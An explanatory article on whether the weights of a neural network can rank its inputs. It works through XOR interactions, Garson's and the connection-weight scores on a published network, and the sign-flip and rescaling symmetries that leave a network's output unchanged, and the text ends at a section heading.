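# Can the weights of a neural network rank its inputs when the inputs interact?

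## What a ranking of inputs claims, and why exclusive-OR tests it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into an output, such as a predicted risk of stroke. It multiplies the inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the sums. A training procedure sets the weights by making repeated small corrections on examples. Once a network predicts well, its users often ask which inputs matter most. A popular way to answer is to rank the inputs by the size of the weights attached to them.

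Anyone who publishes a ranking of a network's inputs based on its weights claims something about how the network uses those inputs, and the claim can be false even if they copied every weight correctly. The practice comes from linear regression, where it works under certain conditions.

### Coefficients in a linear model

A linear model predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs:

y = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

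The coefficient a₁ is the change in y when x₁ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. The direction and size of this change are the same whatever values the other inputs have.

Ranking inputs by the effect of a one-unit change makes the order depend on the choice of units. Suppose that x₁ is body weight in grams, with a coefficient of 0.002, and that x₂ has a coefficient of 0.5. Dividing the body weights by 1000 converts them to kilograms, a change that *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* suggests as an easy aid to interpretation. The coefficient of x₁ becomes 2, so x₁ now ranks above x₂, even though every prediction is the same as before.

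The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the mean). Each coefficient then gives the change in y per standard deviation of the input, so the original units drop out. *Suggested guidelines in reporting results from mediation analysis, standardized or unstandardized?* describes ranking the inputs by the absolute value of their standardised coefficients, with the largest marking the most important input. Wurm and Reitan (2025), in *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses*, quote statisticians who call this practice "dubious" and "misleading". One reason for caution is that the standard deviation depends on the sample, so an input's rank can change merely because the next group of patients is more varied.

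If the inputs are standardised and also uncorrelated, three measures of importance rank them in the same order, by the absolute size of their coefficients. The first is the change in the prediction when xᵢ moves by one standard deviation, which is aᵢ. The second is the share of the variance in y credited to xᵢ. The climate study *Enhanced risk of record-breaking regional temperatures during the 2023–24 El Niño* calculates this share as aᵢ·Cov(xᵢ, y)/Var(y), which here equals aᵢ²/Var(y) because the covariance equals aᵢ. The third is the increase in mean squared error when xᵢ is deleted from the model, which is aᵢ². Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, reach a similar result for pruning. In a linear model trained on squared error, removing the input with the smallest absolute weight amounts to removing the one whose loss should raise the training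 error least. They stress that such methods generally need normalised inputs.

The agreement breaks down when inputs are correlated. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider two inputs that are always equal, with y = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Because x₁ and x₂ never differ, the models 1·x₁ + 0·x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ predict y just as well in every case that can occur. Which coefficients a model ends up with, and therefore how they rank the inputs, depends on the fitting procedure and not on the data.

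Real data usually lie between the two extremes. *Phonetic Imitation from an Individual-Difference Perspective*, a study of how far people imitate a voice they have heard, ranks fifteen standardised predictors in two ways, by absolute coefficient and by how much the model's fit changes when the predictor is removed. The four significant predictors rank highest in the same order on both measures, with the listener's attitude to the speaker first. Below them, the rankings differ slightly. Neuroticism has a larger coefficient than reading span, a memory test (1.47 against 1.36), but removing it changes the fit less (2.1% against 2.8%).

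### From coefficients to a network's weights

A network with one hidden layer computes

y = Σⱼ vⱼ · φ( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ )

In the formula, hidden unit j multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds the products, and adds a constant bⱼ, its bias. It passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. The output then multiplies each hidden unit's result by a second weight vⱼ and adds the products, often with a constant of its own. A weight is a learned number that multiplies a signal on its way from one unit to the next. The w's are the hidden units' incoming weights, and the v's are their outgoing weights. *Lecture 2, Part 1*, from Grosse's course notes, explains that these units are called "hidden" because nobody knows ahead of time what they should compute, so training has to discover it.

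We will use two activation functions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is φ(z) = max{0, z}. It leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, describe it as the choice in many networks of this kind. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and crosses 0 at z = 0.

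Without φ, as Grosse points out, the sums would combine into one, and the network would be a linear model in which the coefficient of xᵢ is Σⱼ vⱼwᵢⱼ. With φ, there is generally no such coefficient. For example, a ReLU unit may receive both x₁ and x₂. If x₂ makes the total negative, the unit outputs 0 and a small change in x₁ has no effect through it. If x₂ makes the total positive, the same change passes through in full. The effect of x₁ therefore depends on x₂, but an importance score calculated from the weights alone (a weight-based score) has to represent this varying effect with one number.

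A neural network's weights depend on the units of its inputs, just as regression coefficients do. Converting an input from grams to kilograms means multiplying all the weights on that input by 1000 to keep the function the same, while every other weight stays unchanged. Comparing weights across inputs therefore makes sense only when the inputs share a scale, either naturally or through standardisation.

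### Three questions behind one word

A good deal of disagreement about rankings arises because people mean different things by "importance". Raskutti and colleagues distinguish these meanings by what it would take for an input to have no importance at all.

One meaning of an input's relevance is how much the network's output moves when that input changes and the others stay fixed. In this sense, an input is irrelevant if changing it never moves the output, and Raskutti and colleagues measure its relevance by the largest movement that changing it alone can produce. This measure uses no data except the range of values that the inputs may take.

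An input's importance can also mean how much accuracy is lost without it. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) defines the predictive power of a set of inputs as how much knowing them reduces the expected error, compared with knowing none. An input's importance is then the predictive power of the full set minus that of the set without the input. To find the predictive power without the input, one can train a new model on the remaining inputs, or average the original model's output over the values the missing input may have, given the values of the others.

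The two meanings can disagree. With the twin inputs, the function ½x₁ + ½x₂ changes when x₁ alone changes, but a model without x₁ predicts just as well because x₂ carries the same information. This disagreement requires redundant inputs. When no input is predictable from the others and the function reproduces the outcome exactly, at least the same inputs are irrelevant under both meanings. Raskutti and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous inputs.

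The third meaning concerns what would happen to the outcome in the real world if somebody changed the thing that the input measures. Suppose a drug prevents strokes solely by lowering blood pressure. A network that receives the patient's blood pressure doesn't need an input recording whether the patient took the drug, and may rightly ignore it, even though the drug works. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) therefore distinguishes a "variable", which is the real-world quantity, from a "feature", which is the number entered into the model. Intervening on a feature only means entering a different number. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) similarly distinguishes "importance" for a model from "impact" on the outcome, and says that practitioners routinely confuse the two, probably harming some business and medical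 decisions.

Inspecting the weights cannot settle the question about the world, because the answer depends on causes outside the network. The discussion below covers how much the output moves and how much accuracy is lost.

### Main effects, interactions and exclusive-OR

Suppose the inputs are independent. The main effect of x₁ is how the output, averaged over the values of the other inputs, varies with x₁. Interaction is the part of the output that cannot be written as a sum of functions of single inputs. A linear model has only main effects.

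The simplest model with an interaction contains a product:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₁x₂

It is tempting to read b₁ as the effect of x₁ here too. Wurm and Reitan show that even authors of statistics textbooks give in to the temptation. But the slope of y in x₁ is now b₁ + b₃x₂, so b₁ describes the effect of x₁ at one place only, where x₂ = 0. (Wurm and Reitan reserve "main effect" for a slope that is the same everywhere; the averaged sense above is broader.)

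Exclusive-OR, or XOR, is a severe case. It is the function of two yes-or-no inputs that equals 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As a formula, x₁ XOR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The product term is needed only when both inputs are 1, where the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1 − 2x₂, which is +1 when x₂ = 0 and −1 when x₂ = 1. The change is always the same size, but its direction depends on x₂. The coefficient of x₁ in the formula is 1 only because of where zero is placed on each input's scale. Measuring both inputs from their midpoint, with z₁ = x₁ − ½ and z₂ = x₂ − ½, turns the same function into ½ − 2z₁z₂, where the coefficient of the first input is 0. Measuring only x₂ from 1 instead makes the coefficient of x₁ equal to −1. Only the product's coefficient,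 −2, stays the same under these shifts, which fits Wurm and Reitan's general point that moving the zero does not change the coefficient of the interaction.

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Whether x₁ is 0 or 1, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it averages ½. The main effect of x₁ is therefore zero, and by symmetry so is that of x₂. The best prediction from x₁ alone is ½, with a mean squared error of ¼, the same as with neither input known. With both inputs known, the error is zero. Raskutti and colleagues use this case to show that an input can be statistically independent of the outcome but stop being independent once another input is known. Guyon and Elisseeff give a version in which the examples form four clouds at the corners of a square. The two classes overlap completely along either axis but are easy to tell apart when both inputs are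 considered together.

A model without hidden units cannot compute XOR, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). For a single unit that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reaches a threshold t, and 0 otherwise, the four rows of the table demand the following:

1. 0 < t, from the row (0, 0).
2. w₂ ≥ t, from the row (0, 1).
3. w₁ ≥ t, from the row (1, 0).
4. w₁ + w₂ < t, from the row (1, 1).

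Conditions 2 and 3 give w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. Because t is positive, 2t is greater than t, which contradicts condition 4. Geometrically, no straight line separates the 1s from the 0s. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) goes through all 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs and finds that a single unit can compute all of them except XOR and its complement. XOR is the two-input case of the parity function, which is 1 when an odd number of its n inputs are 1. *Chapter 9*, a course chapter on Minsky and Papert's analysis, states their theorem that a weighted vote of detectors can compute parity only if at least one detector takes all n inputs. One layer of hidden units is enough for a network to compute XOR.

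XOR is a useful test of a ranking method because the correct answer is beyond dispute, and there is no main effect that could lead a method to that answer for the wrong reason. Most interactions are milder. For the function AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, raising x₁ changes the output by 0 or +1, depending on x₂. The size of the effect varies but its direction never reverses, so a main effect remains for a method to find. However, someone who ranks the inputs of a trained network seldom knows beforehand what interactions it has learned, and so usually can't assume they are mild.

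### The running example

A test of a ranking needs at least one input of the ordinary sort to rank against, so let

y = (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5·x₃

with three independent inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. All three have the same mean (½) and the same standard deviation (½), which means that no fault in a ranking of them can come from the units. The output takes the values 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 equally often.

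The XOR part is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has variance 1/4. The part from x₃ is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability and has variance 1/16. Because the parts are independent, the variance of y is the sum of their variances, 5/16.

Both questions about importance have definite answers here. Flipping x₁ or x₂ always changes the output by 1, and flipping x₃ always changes it by 0.5. The best possible prediction has a mean squared error of 1/4 if only x₁ or only x₂ is missing, and 1/16 if only x₃ is missing. A correct ranking therefore ties x₁ and x₂ for first, because swapping them doesn't change the function, and puts x₃ below them.

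The best linear model of the same data is y = ½ + 0·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 0.5·x₃. Its inputs are uncorrelated and share a scale, so its coefficients are supposed to be trustworthy, and they rank x₃ first and the other two inputs at zero. The coefficients are accurate for the linear model, but that model leaves out the XOR part entirely. A network with hidden units can compute y exactly, and to do so it needs some nonzero weights on both x₁ and x₂.

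## Calculating a ranking from the weights

A network with three inputs and four hidden units has twelve incoming weights and four outgoing ones. Ranking the inputs takes one number per input, so a weight-based score is a rule for condensing sixteen numbers into three. Several such rules are in use, and they differ in whether they include the outgoing weights and whether they keep the plus and minus signs.

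A published network of this size makes the differences easy to see. csiu (2017), in *Day32*, a blog post, reprints its weights from a comparison of importance methods that Ibrahim published in 2013:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from x₁ | −0.8604 | 1.0651 | −0.1392 | 1.0666 |
| from x₂ | −6.6167 | 1.5142 | −5.3051 | 1.3358 |
| from x₃ | −1.7338 | 1.4107 | −1.4207 | 0.7845 |
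| to the output | −5.2075 | 2.0158 | −4.4617 | 1.5858 |

The table leaves out the biases because none of the scores below uses them.

### Adding up the incoming weights

The simplest score is the sum of an input's absolute incoming weights, Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|. Taking absolute values prevents a large negative weight from cancelling a large positive one. The sum is 0.8604 + 1.0651 + 0.1392 + 1.0666 = 3.13 for x₁, 14.77 for x₂ and 5.35 for x₃. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (Song and Li, 2019) traces this score to a 1995 study by Sen and colleagues on predicting corporate mergers.

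Song and Li consider it better to multiply the weights along each path from the input to the output than to use only the incoming weights, because an input's largest weight may lead into a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is almost zero, and so hardly affect the output. rboire, a user of the support forum of the statistical software company SAS, argues for using only the incoming weights. Every input connects to every hidden unit, rboire reasons, so whatever lies beyond the hidden units is common to all inputs and doesn't affect their ranking. This would be right if all inputs distributed their weights over the hidden units in the same proportions, but they generally don't.

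### Garson's score and its two forms

G. David Garson proposed the best-known score in 1991, in the magazine *AI Expert*. An input's score is the sum of its shares of all the hidden units. Its share of a unit is its absolute weight into that unit divided by the sum of all absolute weights into the unit. In Ibrahim's network, the absolute weights into unit 1 add up to 9.21, and x₂ contributes 6.62, so its share is 72%.

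Published versions of the score disagree about how much each unit should count. In what we can call the weighted form, a unit counts in proportion to its absolute outgoing weight:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

In the cancelling form, the outgoing weight stands both above and below the fraction line:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼ|·|vⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|·|vⱼ| ) = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

Since vⱼ is the same for every input at unit j, it cancels, and all units count equally. Either way, the last step is to divide each input's score by the total over all inputs so that the scores add up to 100%.

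Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, attribute the weighted form to Garson and remark that his method puts more emphasis on the outgoing weights than a rival score does. Most users will meet the cancelling form. It appears in Kingston, Maier and Lambert's *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* and in the code of NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021) also use it in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting*. They say that Garson's original article is not available and refer readers to later accounts, including a 1995 paper by Goh. The NeuralNetTools manual page, *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, also refers readers to Goh's appendix. The cancelling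 form has therefore probably spread more through accounts such as Goh's than through Garson's own article.

In the code, multiplying a hidden unit's outgoing weight by a thousand does not change the result. The manual page suggests that it would, because it describes the method as tallying all the weights that lead from an input through the hidden layer to the output.

In Ibrahim's network, x₁ gets 12.4% under the weighted form and 17.9% under the cancelling form. The cancelling form gives x₁ more because it counts all units equally, and x₁ has its largest shares (27% and 33%) at units 2 and 4, whose outgoing weights are small. At units 1 and 3, which have the large outgoing weights, its shares are only 9% and 2%.

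Both forms rank the inputs in the same order here, but they can disagree. Suppose unit A receives weights of 3 from x₁ and 1 from x₂ and has an outgoing weight of 0.1, while unit B receives weights of 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂ and has an outgoing weight of 10. The cancelling form ranks x₁ first, by 54% to 46%, while the weighted form ranks x₂ first, by 66% to 34%. Anyone who reports "Garson's score" should therefore say which formula they used.

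A smaller problem is that some write-ups leave out the absolute value bars. csiu calculates the shares from signed products, which gives the same result in Ibrahim's network because the weights into any one unit all have the same sign. With incoming weights of 3 and −2.9, the signed calculation would give the two inputs "shares" of 3000% and −2900%.

### Keeping the signs or dropping them

The connection-weight score, which Olden and Jackson introduced in 2002, multiplies the two weights on each path and adds the products with their signs:

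Cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·vⱼ

For x₁ in Ibrahim's network, this gives 4.48 + 2.15 + 0.62 + 1.69 = 8.94. The scores of x₂ and x₃ are 63.30 and 19.46. More than half of the score of x₂ comes from unit 1, where −6.6167 × −5.2075 = 34.46. Both weights are negative, so raising x₂ lowers the unit's total, and lowering the unit's output raises y.

de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, credit the formula to Olden and Jackson, but it is older. Mak and Blanning describe a measure by Yoon and colleagues that uses the same sum, divided by a total over all inputs.

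In a network without the activation function φ, this sum would simply be the coefficient of xᵢ. With φ, the slope of the output in xᵢ is

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ · φ′(zⱼ) · wᵢⱼ

where zⱼ is the total that unit j receives and φ′(zⱼ) is the slope of the activation function at that total. The connection-weight score is what remains when every φ′ is set to 1. For a ReLU network, it is the slope at points where all hidden units are active. For a tanh network, it is the slope where every unit's total is exactly zero. There may be no data at such points, or no such points at all.

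The path-strength score drops the signs:

Pᵢ = Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ·vⱼ|

Song and Li credit the idea of using products along paths to Yacoub and Bennani (1997). The score Pᵢ is useful as an upper limit on the size of the output's slope in xᵢ, whatever the inputs are, because the slopes of ReLU and tanh always lie between 0 and 1. If Pᵢ is zero, the output does not depend on xᵢ, but a large Pᵢ does not guarantee that xᵢ has any effect, because units along the paths may be inactive or may offset each other.

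Ibrahim also proposed a score of his own that compares the incoming weights before and after training and adds up the squared changes. csiu objects that it depends on the random weights at the start and ignores the outgoing weights. The following table expresses all the scores for Ibrahim's network as percentages:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute incoming weights | 13.5 | 63.5 | 23.0 |
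| Garson's score, weighted form | 12.4 | 64.9 | 22.7 |
| Garson's score, cancelling form | 17.9 | 57.2 | 24.9 |
| Connection-weight score | 9.8 | 69.0 | 21.2 |
| Path-strength score | 9.8 | 69.0 | 21.2 |
| Squared change during training | 2.8 | 89.9 | 7.3 |

All six scores rank x₂ first and x₁ last. Their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because they are calculated from largely the same numbers and x₂ has the largest absolute weight into every unit. The connection-weight and path-strength scores are equal because all twelve products in this network are positive, so we can't use this network to choose between them.

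The case for keeping the signs comes from Kingston and colleagues. Suppose an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. The two effects should offset each other, they argue, and make the input less important, but Garson's score adds them together. The argument assumes that both units respond at the same time. Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + b)

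Both incoming weights are 1, and the outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so the connection-weight score is 0 and the path-strength score is 2. If b = 0, the two units always cancel, so the output is 0 and the connection-weight score is right. If b = −1, the second unit stays inactive as x rises from 0 to 1, so the output also rises from 0 to 1 and a score of 0 is wrong. The two networks differ only in a bias, so a score that ignores biases gives x the same value in both and must be wrong for one of them.

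Opposing units also occur in practice. Mak and Blanning trained a network on the judgments of 36 MBA students about whether a company should launch a new product, using seven yes-or-no inputs and three hidden units. One unit favoured a launch mainly when the firm was dominant in its industry but financially weak, and another mainly when it was financially strong but not dominant. Together the two units resemble an exclusive-OR of dominance and financial strength. Dominance ranked first on all the weight-based scores. Financial strength ranked second on Garson's score, but the cost of developing the market ranked second on the two signed scores. Mak and Blanning think the difference comes from how the scores are normalised. Cancellation is another likely cause, since financial strength had opposite signs at the two units.

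Kingston and colleagues also suggest that two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. This rule is unreliable. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) computes AND, so its inputs interact even though both weights are positive. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) has weights of opposite sign, but x₁ − x₂ + 1 is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the inputs don't interact.

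### Networks with several hidden layers

With more hidden layers, a path from an input to the output passes through one unit in each layer. Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, multiply all the weights along each path and add up the products. They present this as a generalisation of the connection-weight score. The number of paths grows quickly: in a network with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units, each input has 800 of them. Fortunately nobody has to list them. If W⁽⁰⁾ is the matrix of weights from the inputs to the first hidden layer, W⁽¹⁾ the matrix from there to the next layer, and so on, the product

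W⁽⁰⁾ · W⁽¹⁾ · … · W⁽ᵏ⁾

is a column with one score per input. Replacing every weight by its absolute value before multiplying gives the path-strength score instead. Garson's score has no such standard extension, and NeuralNetTools stops with an error message if the network has more than one hidden layer.

Xing and colleagues use the score to decide which inputs to keep. They replace an input x with two noisy copies, x + cz and x − cz, where z is random noise and c makes the copies as nearly independent as possible, given the other inputs. After training, they calculate the scores L⁺ and L⁻ of the two copies and combine them:

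M = |L⁺ + L⁻| − |L⁺ − L⁻|

M equals twice the smaller of |L⁺| and |L⁻|, and is positive if L⁺ and L⁻ have the same sign and negative if they don't. If x matters, the network should use both copies in the same direction, making M large and positive. If x is irrelevant, M should be equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of inputs with M below −t therefore estimates the number of irrelevant inputs with M above t. This estimate gives the researcher a principled way to choose the cutoff t, which a ranking alone doesn't provide.

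### Who uses these scores, and why

Part of the appeal of ranking inputs by their weights is that it resembles the familiar use of regression coefficients. The NeuralNetTools manual page calls the weights "partially analogous" to these coefficients. A newsletter of the Society of Actuaries (2018) makes the same comparison, saying that coefficients measure importance in a generalised linear model and that the weights leaving each input can do so in a neural network.

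The scores also condense many weights into one number per input. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes forecast radon levels at an underground physics laboratory in the Spanish Pyrenees, so that experimenters can schedule maintenance for weeks when there is little radon to contaminate their detectors. Their best network takes the radon levels of the previous 12 weeks as its inputs and has 55 hidden ReLU units, which have 660 incoming weights and 55 outgoing ones. Garson's score and the connection-weight score each reduce these weights to 12 numbers, and both rank the most recent week first. The importance of earlier weeks falls off faster under the connection-weight score.

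One alternative is to draw the whole network, with thicker lines for larger weights. *Variable importance in neural networks*, a post on the blog R is my friend whose author also wrote NeuralNetTools, describes such diagrams as useless for all but the simplest models. It presents a version of Garson's score that keeps the direction of each effect, on a scale from −1 to 1, and warns that an input with a score of zero probably still has some small effect.

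Weight-based scores need no data or retraining, only a few multiplications per weight. The R function for Garson's score accepts a bare list of weights. Four years after Ibrahim's paper, csiu recalculated several of its scores from a printed table, but could not reproduce the slope-based method because the paper did not give enough information.

None of this shows that the rankings are correct. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, found that Garson's score was the most commonly used in ecology and performed worst in their simulation.

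### Early objections

Wendy Czika, a SAS employee, told rboire on the SAS forum that the company does not generally advise calculating a ranking from the weights, because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. If so, two analysts whose models make identical predictions could publish different rankings. Her colleague Brett Wujek added that a single incoming weight is only a small part of a long chain of nested functions. He suggested training a decision tree to imitate the network's predictions and reading the importance of the inputs from the tree.

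The path-strength score puts an upper bound on an input's effect in ReLU and tanh networks, and the bound can be low enough to be informative. *Let's shed some light on the black box containing Neural Net model* (2014), a post on SAS's blog, therefore goes too far in claiming that neither the size nor the sign of a network's weights can be interpreted because the activation function is nonlinear.

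Song and Li object more specifically that weight-based scores ignore whether units respond. Small changes in the inputs have little or no effect through a ReLU unit with a negative total, or through an S-shaped unit whose total is far from zero, however large the unit's weights are. Song and Li therefore expect weight-based scores to work poorly in deeper networks, where a signal has to get through a responsive unit in every layer, because the product of the weights is the same whether the signal gets through or not.

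The example in the NeuralNetTools manual shows how much this can matter even with one hidden layer. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

| | Bias | from x₁ | from x₂ | to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 13.12 | 1.49 | 0.16 | −0.52 |
| Unit 2 | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.81 |

Suppose the units use the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. Because of its large bias, unit 1 always receives a total above 11, so its output stays between 0.9999 and 1 and is practically constant. Only unit 2 responds noticeably to the inputs, and there the effects of x₁ and x₂ are in the ratio 0.19 to 0.16, or 54% to 46%. The cancelling form of Garson's score gives 72% to 28% because it averages in the very unequal shares at unit 1. The connection-weight scores, −0.93 and −0.21, are further off, at 81% to 19% in absolute terms.

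Mak and Blanning had seen this gap in 1998. Garson's and Yoon's measures, they pointed out, account for the weights on either side of a hidden unit but not for the slope across it. Their remedy is to multiply each product by the unit's average slope over the training examples:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · δⱼ · vⱼ, where δⱼ is the average of φ′(zⱼ)

In the manual's example, δ would be close to 0 for unit 1 and about ¼ for unit 2, which brings the result back to roughly 54% to 46%. But calculating δ requires running the network on data, and avoiding that is one of the main conveniences of a weight-based score. The remedy also uses a single average slope for each unit, even if the unit is active for some examples and inactive for others. An input whose effect changes direction between examples still gets a single score with one sign.

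## Testing the ranking against sign flips and rescaling

Wendy Czika objects to rankings calculated from weights because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Her objection suggests a test. We take a trained network, change its weights in a way that leaves the output the same for every possible input (a function-preserving change), and calculate the ranking again. Both versions compute the same function, so changing x₁ has the same effect on their outputs, and removing x₁ reduces their accuracy by the same amount. If the two rankings disagree, at least one is wrong, and we can't tell which from the weights.

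The test is based on implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same importance scores. This requirement is easy to meet, since a rule that gives every input a score of 1 meets it, but a score that fails it cannot be measuring a property of the function.

### Sign flips and rescaling

Replacing z by −z in the formula for tanh exchanges the two exponentials:

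tanh(−z) = (e⁻ᶻ − eᶻ)/(e⁻ᶻ + eᶻ) = −tanh(z)

A sign flip reverses the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight. A tanh unit with total z and outgoing weight v contributes v·tanh(z) to the output. After a sign flip it contributes (−v)·tanh(−z), which equals v·tanh(z). For a logistic unit, φ(−z) = 1 − φ(z), so we must also add v to the output's constant to keep the output unchanged.

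Because of sign flips, the sign of an incoming weight doesn't show on its own whether an input raises or lowers the output. In Ibrahim's network from the previous section, the weights into and out of hidden units 1 and 3 are all negative, and those into and out of units 2 and 4 are all positive. If the hidden units are tanh or logistic, flipping units 1 and 3 makes all sixteen weights positive. An analyst who concluded from the weight of −6.6167 on x₂ that x₂ lowers the output would conclude the opposite from the flipped network.

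Hidden units also have no natural order, so swapping two of them, together with their weights, does not change the network's output. We can flip each tanh unit or leave it alone, which gives 2ᵐ choices of sign for m units. The units can also be arranged in m! orders, so there are 2ᵐ·m! versions of the same network. That is 8 versions for two units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

ReLU units do not allow sign flips, because ReLU(−1) is 0 and not −1. They do allow a change of scale. For any positive number c,

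ReLU(c·z) = max{0, c·z} = c·max{0, z} = c·ReLU(z)

so (v/c)·ReLU(c·z) = v·ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c therefore preserves the function. This change is a rescaling. Every unit can have its own c, so a ReLU network has infinitely many versions. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that this costs exactly one degree of freedom per hidden unit, provided that the input and every hidden layer contain at least two units. A network with three inputs and three hidden units has 16 adjustable numbers, counting biases and the output's constant, but its functions vary in only 13 independent ways.

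Tanh units cannot be rescaled exactly, but the rescaling is nearly exact when their totals are small, because tanh is almost a straight line near zero. If a unit's total is 0.1, halving its incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weight changes its contribution by 0.25%. The function the network computes therefore determines the size of a tanh unit's incoming weights in principle, but only loosely if the unit's total always stays small.

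### Are there any other changes?

Two more changes leave the network's output unchanged for any activation function. Duplication replaces a unit with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight. The other change adds a cancelling pair, two units with identical incoming weights and biases but outgoing weights u and −u, so their contributions to the output cancel.

Both changes make the network larger than it needs to be. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that such redundancy is the only other source of ambiguity in tanh networks with one hidden layer. If no smaller network computes the same function, the function determines the weights up to sign flips and reordering. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, extended this result to tanh networks with several hidden layers, provided that the weights and biases are nonzero, the biases within a layer differ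 in absolute value, and certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Almost every choice of weights meets these conditions. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey Sussmann's result and its successors in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

ReLU networks are harder to pin down. According to Zhao and colleagues, a theorem from 2020 rules out everything except reordering and rescaling in networks with one hidden layer, unless two units switch on and off along the same boundary. That cannot be the whole list of exceptions. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give a counterexample with one input:

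ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1

Both sides of the equation are 0 between x = 0 and x = 1, and rise with a slope of size 1 as x moves away from that interval in either direction. The right-hand side reverses the direction of both units, even though they switch at different places, 0 and 1.

The example works because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Turning a ReLU unit around, by reversing its incoming weights and bias but not its outgoing weight, changes the output by a linear amount, −v·z. If we turn several units around and these amounts add up to a constant, the output's own constant can absorb the difference. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that nothing else is possible in a network with one hidden layer, once we have merged duplicates and removed idle units. Only reordering and rescaling remain if three conditions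 hold:

1. Every outgoing weight is nonzero.
2. No two units have proportional incoming weights and biases.
3. No group of units has products vⱼ·wᵢⱼ that add up to zero for every input at once, even if we may reverse the sign of any unit's products first.

Almost every choice of weights satisfies all three.

With more hidden layers there are more exceptions. Every hidden layer after the first receives the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative, so a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all negative never switches on. One whose incoming weights and bias are all positive never switches off and behaves like a linear unit. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, work out all the possibilities for two hidden layers when the first is no wider than the input. Their bounds imply that at most 82% of weight settings (measured by volume)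 are free of extra ambiguity with three inputs and three units in each hidden layer, and at least 99% are with ten inputs and ten units per layer. This agrees with experiments on randomly initialised networks by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, where extra ambiguity became rarer as networks got wider and more common as they got deeper. Removable units are not the only cause of extra ambiguity, since Grillo and Montúfar construct networks that have none and whose weights can still vary in ways beyond rescaling.

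These theorems matter to anyone who interprets a network's insides. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, argue that such interpretations mean more when the function fixes the weights up to reordering and rescaling. They give conditions under which agreement on a limited region of inputs is enough. However, all these results concern networks that agree exactly. If two networks agree only closely, their weights may be nothing alike. Take

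y = 100·ReLU(x) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.0001)

The output stays between 0 and 0.01, but the outgoing weights are 100 and −100. The pair almost cancels, and no theorem about exact equality rules out such a pair.

### The scores under four changes

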